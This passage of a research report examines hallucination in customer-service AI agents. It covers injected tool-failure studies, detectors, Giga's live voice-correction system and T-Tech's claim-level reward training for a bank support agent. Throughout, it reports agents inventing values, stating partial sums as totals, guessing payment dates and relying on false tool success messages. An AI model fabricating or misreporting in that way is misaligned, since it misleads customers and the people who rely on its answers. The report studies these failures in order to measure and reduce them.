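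In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested the effect of the returned content more directly. They gave four agents general office-style tasks involving files, databases and web requests. For each task, they kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents asserted wrong or unsupported values in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. In one run, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750. Telling the agents never to fabricate reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%.

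Newer models may handle clear error messages much better than the 39.7% on MultiWOZ suggests. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as account balances and made every tool call fail. When the tool reported an error, the model never invented a value or a false excuse. When the tool reported success but redacted the value, the model invented one or the other in 45.3% of replies. Smaller models had higher overall rates, so the size of the models in the database study probably explains part of the gap.

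In Sethi and colleagues' test, adding one instruction cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. The instruction told the model to write a line saying whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering. Like Guided-Retry, this gives the model an alternative to answering the question, and it doesn't require an error label from the database.

An agent can give a wrong answer after a tool failure without hallucinating. If a tool silently drops half the rows, an agent that adds up the rest is reporting its evidence faithfully, like the agent that quotes an outdated refund policy. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research databases for such failures by sending queries with plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter. Eleven databases returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least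 one mistake, and one count was 691 times too large.

An agent that repeats such a count is hallucinating only if it has seen evidence that the count is wrong. Dip and colleagues provided that evidence by attaching a warning to suspect counts, but the agents still reported the flagged number in 64.4% of the warned runs. Withholding the number worked much better, cutting wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%. The agents then mostly replied that they could not determine the count, so customers of such a system would get fewer answers overall.

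### Detecting the errors automatically

Text-pattern checks cover one reply at a time. In *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026) check whether the facts in a conversation can all be true at once, an idea two of them first proposed in 2024. In their example, a database lists three restaurants in the city centre, Taberna (Spanish, cheap), Espana (Spanish, moderate) and Beirut (Lebanese, cheap). A customer asks for Spanish food, and the agent says there are three Spanish restaurants. When the customer asks for a cheap one, the agent offers Beirut.

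The method first marks every value and count in the conversation as a variable. It then applies six kinds of rule. One requires each value to be of the right type, so "north" can't be a cuisine. Two more keep repeated values the same and values in a list different. The remaining three compare the conversation with the database, depending on whether the agent says there are no matches, at least one or an exact number. The example breaks two rules:

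$$|\{\,i \in \text{database} : \text{food}_i = \text{Spanish}\,\}| = x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1 = x_{11}$$

In the first rule, the left side is 2 because the database has two Spanish restaurants, but the agent's count *x*₂ is 3. In the second, the customer's cuisine *x*₁ is Spanish, but the agent's *x*₁₁ is Lebanese. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy every rule, then finds the valid version closest to the original. Here it changes "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish" and "Beirut" to "Taberna".

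Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 MultiWOZ dialogues, half of which they had corrupted with random changes. It classified 91.6% correctly when it used the dataset's human annotations to find the variables, and 75.9% when GPT-4o found them. Guessing would give 50%. The rules cover only values and counts, so a false "I've booked your table" would probably pass. The rules also compare the reply with the database, not with what the agent saw. If the search times out and the agent guesses a restaurant that happens to exist, the guess satisfies the rules even though nothing the agent saw supports it.

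Another detector learned from synthetic errors because real ones were scarce and expensive to label. Pan, Cadamuro and Groh, in *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, made each error by borrowing a reply from another dialogue. They chose the candidate with the highest score:

$$S_h = S_r - S_s$$

*S*_r measures how closely the borrowed reply relates to the conversation, and *S*_s measures how similar it is to the correct reply. A reply with a high score is therefore on topic but wrong. In one dialogue about guesthouses, the correct reply asked which area of town the customer wanted, and the method chose "I don't have anything in that area."

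Pan and colleagues trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to separate correct replies from borrowed ones. It correctly classified 85.2% of synthetic test replies and 81.4% of 500 real ChatGPT replies that people had labelled. GPT-4 correctly classified 77.1% of the real replies. But only 17.6% of the real replies were hallucinations, so a detector that approved every reply would have scored 82.4%. DistilBERT's accuracy on the real replies therefore doesn't show whether it caught many of the hallucinations.

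A check can also compare the answer with the tool results. Kaynar and colleagues first had a language model judge whether an answer was fabricated, but the model rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. They then used ordinary code to check whether the main values in an answer appeared in any tool output, and had a second model supervise the agent's steps. Together, these changes lowered the share of runs with a fault in which the agent fabricated an answer from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the tool returned only partial data, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the wrong totals came from rows that the tool had returned.

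### Why injected faults do not give a live rate

A live hallucination rate depends on how often tools fail as well as on what agents say afterwards. For hallucinations that follow a failure:

$$h_{\text{live}} = \sum_k f_k\,h_k$$

Here *f*_k is the share of live turns with failure type *k*, and *h*_k is the share of those turns in which the agent hallucinates. An injected-fault test estimates *h*_k but not *f*_k, because the researchers choose how often each failure occurs. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues made three quarters of their searches fail. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a test of retail agents, injects faults into 40% of tool calls and states that this "is not an estimate of real API failure rates".

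If 2% of an agent's live turns had a failed search, with the same mix of failure types as on MultiWOZ, those failures would lead to hallucinations in 0.8% of all turns at the Naive rate of 40.6%. If 20% of turns had a failed search, they would lead to hallucinations in 8.1%. Empty results could plausibly make up 90% of failures, because customers often ask for things that don't exist. If they did, and the other two types made up 5% each, Guided-Retry would reduce hallucinations after failures by 28% instead of 50%.

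The *h*_k values may not carry over to live conversations either. The database study used only first messages, so it didn't test what happens when a customer pushes back. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations in the τ-bench shop and a similar airline test, and in some of them the tool reported a successful flight change that it had not made. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those, the agent never saw anything that contradicted the report, and in 27 it saw the unchanged booking only after relying on the report. The agent had already seen the contradiction in the other 17. Those 17 runs, 12% of the total, are the only ones that contained a hallucination when judged by the evidence available at the time, although agents relied on something false in 72%.

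## Giga's voice agent: counting hallucinations in 1.2 million turns

A company that records its own calls can try to measure a live hallucination rate, which injected faults can't provide. Giga sells AI agents for customer service. *Real-Time Hallucination Correction at Zero Latency Cost* (Dinne, Alluri and Maiti, May 2026) reports that Giga's voice agent hallucinated in 4–5% of turns before correction and in under 1% afterwards, across about 1.2 million turns of live calls.

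Giga wrote this account of its own product and repeats its figures in sales material, but the account gives enough detail to check some of the figures against each other.

### What Giga counts

Giga sorts hallucinations into three categories.

| Category | What the agent had to go on | What the agent says |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction contradiction** | Its instructions forbid refunds on subscription plans | It offers to refund the caller's subscription |
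| **Context contradiction** | It has already confirmed that the caller is on the Basic plan | It refers to the caller's Premium features |
| **Fabrication** | Neither the instructions nor the conversation contains a phone number | It gives the caller a phone number |

Giga ranks instruction contradictions as the most serious category, because the agent is doing something the company told it not to do. This category can also include replies that make no unsupported claims. For example, an agent told never to discuss competitors breaks that rule even if it describes one accurately. Giga does not split the 4–5% by category, so the rate of unsupported claims alone could be lower.

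The system that detects these errors reads the agent's instructions (which include knowledge-base content), the recent conversation and the sentence it is checking. Dinne and colleagues do not list tool results among its inputs. If the conversation history also omits them, the system could flag correct account balances as errors and could not check a claim such as "I've cancelled your order."

### Why the errors happen

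Giga attributes the hallucinations mainly to the time limit on a spoken reply. A voice agent has about one second to start talking before the conversation feels broken. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, hallucinate less but often need several seconds to begin, so voice systems tend to use faster models without reasoning. Giga's *Teaching a language model to stop thinking out loud* (2026), which describes a later preference-training experiment, also gives latency as the reason for switching reasoning off.

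Giga publishes no comparison of the same agent with and without reasoning, but *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested three voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 service tasks. With clear audio, they completed 31–51% of the tasks, while GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% in text. The best voice results came close to those of text models without reasoning, which suggests that the lack of reasoning explains much of the gap. But the test measured completed tasks rather than hallucinations, and a voice agent can also fail because it misheard a customer's name.

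The time limit has loosened since those models came out. OpenAI says its GPT-Realtime-2 brings "GPT-5-class reasoning" to live speech, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Realtime Voice AI for Translation, Transcription, and Task Handling* (2026). Its GPT-Live passes harder questions to a reasoning model in the background and keeps talking while it waits, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*. Other systems covered in *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) work out the next stretch of speech while the current one plays. Giga's claim that voice agents cannot use reasoning models to write their replies is therefore now too strong.

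Giga names three more causes, mostly to explain the errors that remain after correction:

- **Gaps in the knowledge base.** A caller asks something new that no document covers, and the agent answers anyway.
- **Ambiguous instructions.** If a rule allows returns "within 30 days" without saying whether the period starts at purchase or delivery, the agent and the company may read it differently.
- **Lost context in long calls.** In a 20-minute call, the system summarises older turns to save space. A fact from the first minute can disappear, and a later contradiction of it then goes unnoticed.

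The report gives no counts for any of these, so it doesn't show which one a company should fix first.

### Checking speech while it plays

As a safeguard, a second model could approve each reply before the caller hears it. Giga estimates that this would add three to four seconds of silence to every turn, including the roughly 96% that need no correction.

Giga avoids the delay because a model writes faster than a person can comfortably listen. On its rough figures, a fast model takes 0.6 seconds to produce its first token (a word or part of a word) and then writes about 75 tokens a second. A 30-word reply is finished in just over a second but takes 10 to 12 seconds to speak. The check runs in between:

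1. The fast model writes the reply sentence by sentence.
2. As each sentence is finished, the system sends it to text-to-speech software, which starts playing it, and also to a detector.
3. The detector, a reasoning model, takes about three seconds to compare the sentence with the instructions and the conversation. It returns a label, a severity score and the words at fault.
4. If the severity is above a set threshold, the fast model writes a correction with the help of a note on what was wrong. If it is below the threshold, the system lets the sentence through.

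If the detector catches an error before the wrong words play, the system replaces them with the correction. If the words have already played, the agent says "Actually, let me correct that" and gives the right answer. If the detector misses the error, the caller hears it and gets no correction.

Errors near the start of a reply are the hardest to stop. At Giga's speaking rate, a caller hears about eight words in the three seconds that the detector needs. Giga's example of a silent correction is a reply that begins "Your copay for specialist visits is" and continues with a false "$0" (a copay is the patient's share of a medical bill). Those six words take 2 to 2.4 seconds to say, so the caller would probably hear the false amount unless another sentence came first or the audio started late. Later sentences are safer because the detector can check them while the first one is still playing.

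A faster detector would catch more errors in time. Infinitus, which makes voice agents for healthcare calls, tried the same design on simulated calls with deliberately inserted errors. *The 'GhostEdit' test* reports that Infinitus' detector needed about 0.2 seconds to reject a bad sentence. When the wrong words had already played, the correction began about a quarter of a second after they ended. Infinitus had not deployed the system and gives no detection rate. The inserted errors, such as a copay that differs from the knowledge base, are probably easier to detect than a violation of one instruction in a long list.

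### Correction notes that made the agent hedge

In early experiments, Giga left the correction notes in the conversation after each repair. The agent then hedged at twice the baseline rate, adding phrases like "I believe" and "If I'm not mistaken" even to correct answers. Dinne and colleagues think the record of past corrections made the model less confident about everything.

Giga began deleting each note after using it for one repair, which reduced the hedging substantially. Infinitus discards its notes for the same reason. Hedging can also distort a measured hallucination rate if a judge is more lenient with "I believe your copay is $0" than with the plain claim.

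### Do the figures agree?

Giga first tried a small classifier to detect hallucinations. It caught invented phone numbers but missed replies that contradicted the agent's instructions, apparently because a rule against refunds and an offer of a refund share most of their words. Giga replaced it with a reasoning model that caught 94–97% of hallucinations on an internal benchmark, depending on the category.

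The live figures imply a lower detection rate than the benchmark's. Giga says the detector misses a hallucination in about 1% of turns. If 4–5% of turns contain one, the detector misses 20–25% of hallucinations and catches about 75–80%. At the benchmark rate, it would miss hallucinations in only 0.1–0.3% of turns.

Several things could explain the difference. The live system deliberately lets through errors below the severity threshold, because Giga considers a false correction worse than a missed hallucination. Live calls also include ambiguous rules and summarised conversations, which a benchmark may not. Giga also built the benchmark around its own use case. On FaithBench, a public test that Dinne and colleagues cite, language-model judges reached a balanced accuracy of only about 62%, where guessing gives 50%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad answers caught and the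 share of good answers cleared.) FaithBench is made up of difficult summaries, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but its result is a reason not to expect 94–97% from such detectors in general.

The "under 1%" figure also leaves out errors that the agent spoke and then corrected, so it understates how often callers hear something false. Giga does not say how many of these errors there were. If the detector caught a hallucination in 3.5% of turns, and a quarter of those reached the caller before the correction, callers would hear a false claim in about 1.9% of turns, nearly double the reported rate.

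Giga reports that fewer than 0.3% are false positives, meaning good replies that the detector flags, but does not say what the percentage is of. Over 1.2 million turns, the system made at most about 3,400 needless corrections if the figure is a share of good turns, or fewer than 150 if it is a share of flagged turns.

Two months later, Giga published *Real-Time Hallucination Correction Benchmark for AI Customer Service* (2026), which recommends that tests of such systems report denominators, confidence intervals and the errors that reached customers, and that independent people review the replies. The May report includes the number of turns but no confidence interval for its live rates, no separate count of errors that callers heard, and no independent review.

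### Correcting a flagged rate

The correction for judge errors from Lee and colleagues also works for a live detector. In terms of the detector's sensitivity *s* (the share of bad turns that it flags) and its false-positive rate FPR (the share of good turns that it flags), the formula is:

$$h = \frac{f - \text{FPR}}{s - \text{FPR}}$$

As before, *h* is the true hallucination rate and *f* the share of turns flagged.

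Giga does not publish its flagged rate, but 3.8% would fit its other figures: about 3.5% of turns caught correctly, plus 0.3% flagged by mistake. With a sensitivity of 78%, the middle of the range that the live figures imply, the true rate is:

$$h = \frac{0.038 - 0.003}{0.78 - 0.003} = 4.5\%$$

With a sensitivity of 95%, close to the benchmark result, the same flags give a rate of 3.7%. The table also includes a sensitivity of 50% to show the rate if the detector were much weaker than Giga thinks.

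| Sensitivity | True rate, share of all turns | Missed, share of all turns | Bad turns expected among 2,000 unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 4 |
| 78% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 21 |
| 50% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 73 |

The detector flags 3.8% of turns in every row, so its flags alone can't show which row is right, even with a bigger sample. The claimed improvement also depends on the detector's sensitivity. If every flagged error led to a good correction, the system would remove 95%, 78% or 50% of hallucinations, depending on the row.

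### Auditing the turns that nobody flagged

Giga's figures count the hallucinations that its detector caught plus those that its quality reviewers found. Dinne and colleagues call the 1% "a lower bound" because hallucinations that both miss are "invisible" to the company, and they do not know how many there are. The "under 1%" rate therefore includes only known errors, as does the 4–5% baseline.

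Reviewers could estimate how common these errors are by drawing unflagged turns at random and comparing each one with the evidence the agent had. The last column of the table shows how the result would depend on the detector's sensitivity. An audit of 2,000 unflagged turns should find about 21 bad ones if the sensitivity is 78%, but only about 4 if it is 95%. The 95% Wilson intervals for those two results, 0.7–1.6% and 0.1–0.5%, do not overlap, so the audit could distinguish the two sensitivities. Turns picked because of complaints, like public incidents, can't be used to estimate a rate. Giga says its reviewers measure the detector's misses on live conversations, but it doesn't say how they choose those conversations. A large random sample would have let Giga estimate the number it says it doesn't know.

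The precision of the final rate depends much more on the size of this audit than on the number of calls. Suppose a company knows the detector's verdict on all 1.2 million turns, but people have labelled only 1,000 good turns and 100 bad ones. If the detector has a sensitivity of 78% and a false-positive rate of 0.3%, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points for an estimated hallucination rate of 4.5%. Another million unlabelled turns would barely narrow that range. At that rate, people would have to label about 2,200 randomly chosen turns to find 100 bad ones.

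When human labels are scarce, a company can make slightly better use of them with the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). The method estimates the failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and keeps the last two within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. A version that treated confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

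Without such labels, an automatic check can mislead badly. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested their company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand in simulated conversations of five to nine customer turns. The automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 separate defects in them, including problems with what was in the customer's cart. Not all of the defects were hallucinations. The correction formula can't repair this result, because when *f* is zero it returns zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is.

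The model that scored the conversations had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the pass/fail check did not use these notes. That check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. A low flagged rate may therefore reflect how a company connected its detector rather than the quality of the model inside it.

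A weak detector that flags some conversations can be almost as hard to correct for as one that flags none. If a check catches 18–22% of defects and flags 10% of conversations, Zhang and colleagues calculate a true defect rate of anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how often the check wrongly flags good conversations. Fiedler explains that when the denominator in the correction formula is small, a slight error in any input changes the result greatly.

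Human reviewers also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8. In nearly all of the disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. An audit by a single reviewer will therefore tend to underestimate the defect rate, and having a second reviewer label at least part of the sample would show roughly by how much.

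### Microsoft's detector for text

A team at Microsoft faced similar problems with text, where a delay of a second or two matters less. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; NAACL 2025 industry track) describes their system, which they tested mainly on summaries of documents and transcripts. Three small models check for unsupported names, sentences that don't follow from the source, and individual unsupported words, and a fourth combines their scores. The two slower models took 1.2 and 1.3 seconds per request, compared with 7.9 for GPT-4. GPT-4 rewrites flagged outputs before the user sees them.

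In a month of live traffic, Giga's system blocked 3.2% of outputs when it could only detect errors, and 0.58% when it could also rewrite them. Both figures count only the outputs that the detector rejected and omit the errors it missed, so the drop does not show whether users saw fewer hallucinations. On an internal set of 1,400 summaries, the best of the three small models caught about 67% of hallucinations.

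Wang and colleagues also had a person check the system's work on 630 summary points. The system had flagged 25, and 15 of those contained hallucinations. The 10 false alarms were about 1.6% of the points without hallucinations, more than five times Giga's 0.3% if Giga's figure is also a share of turns without hallucinations.

The rewriting fixed 10 of the 15 real hallucinations, or 67%. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 42% to 85%. Giga does not report what share of its corrections work, and counts a hallucination as corrected once its detector has caught it. If a third of Giga's corrections also failed, another 1.2% of turns would still contain a hallucination, more than doubling the rate it reports.

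## T-Tech's support agent: learning from human replies it cannot verify

Giga corrects hallucinations after its model has written them. T-Tech, which runs a support agent for a bank, tried to train a model to write fewer. It had an archive of replies by human operators to train on, but about a quarter of the factual claims in those replies lacked full support in anything the agent could see. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe how T-Tech checked the replies claim by claim and trained only on the claims it could verify. They work for T-Tech and are reporting on its product.

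The agent answers text-chat questions about a referral programme that gives customers a bonus for bringing in a friend. Its seven tools look up applications, offers and rules, but can't change anything. After a customer's message, the agent answers, asks a clarifying question, hands the conversation to an operator, or sends it back to general routing.

### What the operators could see

T-Tech built a checking agent called Walker, which runs on GPT-5.2. Walker split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each one in the knowledge base and the recorded tool results. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims. The share of replies with no unresolved claim or question was lower, at 54.8%, because a typical reply makes about three claims and a single unresolved one excludes the whole reply.

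About half of the roughly 2,190 unresolved claims concerned customer records that the agent lacked or had only in part. About 580 were general rules that no document contained, and about 480 concerned service procedures, such as whether the bank can reconsider a decision.

Most of these claims were probably true. In T-Tech's manual review, operators appeared to be wrong in at most about 5% of the examples inspected. The operators had seen information that the agent could not see. An agent that made the same claims from its own evidence would still be hallucinating, like the agent that guesses a refund time correctly.

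Walker also raises false alarms, because T-Tech tuned it to miss as few gaps as possible. In a check of 100 examples, 66% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 90% of the real ones. If those rates hold for all 8,680 claims, the share without full support is about 18% (25.2% × 0.66 / 0.90) rather than the 25% Walker flagged.

### How copying an operator teaches an agent to invent

In an invented example, a customer has met all the conditions for a bonus and asks when it will arrive. The operator checks an internal payment schedule and writes, "You'll have it on Thursday." The agent's tools return only that the conditions are met.

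Supervised fine-tuning on this reply raises the probability of "Thursday" even though nothing in the context points to it. In other conversations that look the same to the agent, operators name other days. All of these replies name some day, so the model learns to name one. None of them says "I can't see the payment date", because the operators could always see it.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what happens in such cases, using simulated agents that had to find their way around. A learner that imitates a better-informed teacher perfectly ends up with the teacher's average behaviour:

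$$\pi_{\text{learner}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big]$$

Here *o* is what the learner sees, *s* is everything the teacher sees, and π is the probability of taking action *a*. If operators said "Thursday" in 30% of the conversations that look alike to the agent, the agent will say "Thursday" in 30% of such conversations, whatever the real date is.

An agent that imitates good decisions can make bad ones when it lacks information its teacher had. In an example by Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces four doors. The first opens with a code and earns 1 point. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points each. The teacher knows which door earns 2 points and always opens it. The imitator doesn't know, so it picks one of those three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It never learns to use the first door, which is the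 safe option, because the teacher never opens it. For a support agent, the safe option is to say that it can't see the date or to hand the customer over.

The error can then grow. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows why a model trained on an expert's actions may treat its own statements as evidence. When an operator says "Thursday", that is good evidence that the schedule lists Thursday, and the model learns this connection from the archive. If the model then produces "Thursday" as a guess, it continues as if the schedule listed Thursday. It might then tell the customer that the money will arrive before the weekend.

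Experiments with real dialogue models fit this account, although none tests it cleanly. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had linguists check human replies in a dataset where one speaker was supposed to base their replies on a short text. 62% of the replies went beyond the text, often by adding opinions or personal experiences. GPT-2, trained on this data, went beyond the text in 81% of its replies. A model built to stay close to the text went beyond it in only 36%, but 42% of its replies were uncooperative, mostly because they copied chunks of the text that didn't fit the conversation.

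A model can also copy a teacher's confidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a teacher, which was a copy of the same model that could also see a worked demonstration. On tool-use tasks, the trained model's average stated confidence was 99.6%, but only about 68% of its answers were correct. The gap was just as wide before training, so imitation preserved the overconfidence rather than creating it. When the team replaced the teacher's confidence with the model's own success rate, the model's stated confidence fell to 69.9%, within a percentage point of its accuracy.

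Interference between similar facts is a rival explanation for hallucinations after fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models hallucinated more as they learned facts that were new to them. One possible reason is that training on answers to every question teaches a general habit of answering. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with made-up facts. New facts about invented places with realistic names damaged what the model knew about real places, but a million facts about random codes did almost no damage. A general habit of guessing should have caused similar damage in both cases, so Kaplan and colleagues mainly blame interference. However, their models answered from memory, while a support agent should answer from its records, so the result doesn't rule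 out the problem with the invented payment date.

According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of related training methods, a model can safely copy what a better-informed teacher knows if it can reconstruct that information from what it will see in use. For example, an operator may know a bonus amount from memory, but the agent can safely learn to state it if a tool returns the amount. T-Tech's approach applies this criterion separately to each claim in a reply.

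### Turning unresolved claims into documents and tools

T-Tech first used the unresolved claims to improve the agent's evidence. Walker sorted them by what was missing and grouped those with the same gap. An editor then read five examples from each documentation group and searched the company's other documents for the answer. If nobody had written it down, the editor asked the team responsible.

In one case, an operator had told a customer that a status would update within 96 hours. Walker found no such rule, so the editor added it to the knowledge base. The knowledge base now supports an agent's reply that gives the 96-hour figure, without any change to the model. Gaps in customer data led to requests to developers for better tools, and unclear service rules led to changes in the agent's instructions.

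The knowledge base grew from about 34,000 to 47,000 tokens. According to T-Tech, analysing a report took one day, editing took about five days and tool development took about a week. The share of claims and questions with full support rose from 60.0% in the first run to 75.9% in the last. The runs aren't strictly comparable, because T-Tech changed its checking instructions along the way and tool records may have been missing from the first run. The agent also can't access some customer records, so better documents alone could not bring the figure to 100%.

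### A reward built from claims

T-Tech then had to train a model on replies that still contained unverifiable claims. It first had a language model rewrite each reply using only supported claims, then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on the results. The trained agent addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of test cases. Stoianov and colleagues think the deleted claims were sometimes what answered the question. In the payment example, deleting "on Thursday" leaves a polite reply with no useful information.

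The team got better results with GRPO, which scores several sampled replies to each request and favours those above the average. This is reward-based training and involves no preference pairs. The operator's reply is never the "chosen" answer. It supplies a list of verified claims, and the model earns part of its reward for including them. T-Tech sampled eight replies to each of 4,270 past requests and calculated the reward for a text reply as:

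$$R = \min\big(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c) + 0.2\,p\,q\big)\; w_{\text{rule}}\; w_{\text{traj}}$$

- *p* is **precision**, which measures how well the evidence that the agent retrieved in this conversation supports the claims in its reply. A reply with no factual claims can score at most 0.6.
- *c* is **coverage**, the extent to which the reply includes the operator's verified claims. T-Tech normally lowers it if the reply fails to address the customer's need.
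- *q* is **retrieval**, the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent looked up. It is 0 if the request needed none.
- *w*_rule is a **penalty for breaking rules**. It falls from 1 towards 0.4 as violations add up, for instance if the agent tells an invited friend how large the inviter's bonus is.
- *w*_traj is a **penalty for runaway or malformed output**. It halves the reward if, for example, one model call generates more than 5,000 tokens.

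A reply that addresses the customer's need, looks up everything relevant and breaks no rules scores 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.15, or about 0.64, if its precision is 0.75 and its coverage is 0.5. Removing the unsupported claim raises precision to 1 and the score to 0.85. Adding the operator's remaining verified claims instead, with precision still at 0.75, raises the score to 0.90.

Handoffs and exits receive no reward unless simple checks show that they are appropriate, for instance because the customer asked for a human. Even an appropriate handoff receives less reward if another of the eight samples is a text reply with a higher score, which pushes the model towards answering.

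### Grounding against answering

Stoianov and colleagues trained a separate model with each version of the reward and tested each model on 500 requests that T-Tech's older bot had passed to a human. GPT-5.5 judged the replies, flagging violations of response rules as well as unsupported or distorted claims, so the rates below cover more than hallucination as this report defines it. GPT-5.5 also judged intent match, the share of outcomes that address the customer's need.

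| Reward | Text answers flagged (%) | Intent match (%) | Requests answered in text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of all operator claims | 82.4 | 89.4 | 81.6 |
| Coverage of verified claims | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Precision | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Precision and coverage of all claims | 39.1 | 72.6 | 81.2 |
| Precision and coverage of verified claims | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| The same, plus retrieval | 26.7 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
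| The same, plus a rule penalty | 17.2 | 59.1 | 79.8 |
| The same, with more weight on precision | 12.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| The same, with a penalty based on expert feedback | 8.1 | 70.5 | 89.3 |
| Final reward, with length and format penalties | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 |

Rewarding only coverage produced agents that addressed customers' needs but made things up. An agent that invents a payment date for every customer still answers the question, and the coverage reward doesn't penalize the invention. Rewarding only precision cut the flagged share to 24.8%, but intent match fell by 25 points because agents can easily avoid unsupported claims by giving short or evasive replies.

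The table also gives the best available measure of how much harm the operators' unverifiable claims did. Removing them from the coverage target lowered the flagged share by 5.7 points when coverage was the whole reward, and by 6.6 points when T-Tech combined coverage with precision. Adding precision to verified coverage lowered the share by 44 points. Copying better-informed people therefore seems to be a cause of hallucinations here, but a much smaller one than the lack of a penalty for unsupported claims. The untrained model, which had not learned from any operator replies, already had a flagged share of 68.6%. T-Tech did not fine-tune a model on unedited operator replies, which would have been the most direct test.

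The earlier versions combined the two scores with the harmonic mean, 2*pc*/(*p* + *c*), which gives 0.67 both to a fully supported reply with half the operator's claims and to a half-supported reply with all of them. The final formula favors precision, giving the first reply 0.65 and the second 0.50 before the retrieval bonus and penalties.

The biggest late improvement used comments from professional assessors on 674 of the agent's answers. T-Tech turned recurring complaints into ten automatic checks, such as whether the agent explains a delayed payment properly. It also added a separate penalty for missing the customer's need. With these changes, intent match rose by 10 points and the flagged share still fell. T-Tech made all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

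Researchers who train models on general knowledge have run into the same trade-off. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for the share of its claims that web searches supported. The share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the new answers to the old model's only 43.5% of the time. In an early experiment, a model asked about an immigration lawyer said little about him and listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance raised the preference rate to 54.4%, and 68.1% of claims were supported.

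Those gains may be hard to repeat. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce five such training methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and could not fully reproduce any of them. On a shared test, only two gains over the untrained model were significant; one was small, and the other came from a model that gave extremely short answers. The rewards mostly favoured length, format or brevity. The comparison was not entirely fair to Chen and colleagues' method, since one reproduction used only a tenth of the original training steps.

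Claim-level rewards should work better for a support agent than for general knowledge, because the evidence is a fixed set of documents and records. Amatya and colleagues found that measured precision fell by about 20 points when they checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results. T-Tech gives its judge exactly what the agent retrieved. The agent can still pad its replies with true but irrelevant claims, which keep precision high, but one of the ten checks penalises misleading extra detail.

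### Fewer errors per answer, but hardly fewer per request

The next table compares the final agent with the alternatives on the same 500 requests. T-Tech trained the SFT model on GPT-5.5's handling of real requests, after removing the examples that its hallucination judge flagged. The "requests" column is the flagged share multiplied by the share of requests that the agent answered in text.

| Model | Text answers flagged (%) | Requests answered in text (%) | Requests with a flagged answer (%) | Intent match (%) |
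|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 68.6 | 72.3 | 49.6 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5 | 71.7 | 12.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 with self-critique | 15.8 | 70.9 | 11.2 | 82.9 |
| SFT | 13.6 | 60.2 | 8.2 | 80.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9.4 | 77.0 | 7.2 | 74.2 |
| GRPO (final) | 8.6 | 88.9 | 7.6 | 71.5 |

GRPO's rate is 5 points lower than SFT's as a share of text answers, but about half a point lower as a share of requests, or roughly 38 bad answers in 500 requests against 41. On a second set of 500 requests from two weeks later, which T-Tech had not used to choose between rewards, GRPO's rate was 7.1% of text answers against 11.2% for SFT, and 6.1% of requests against 6.4%.

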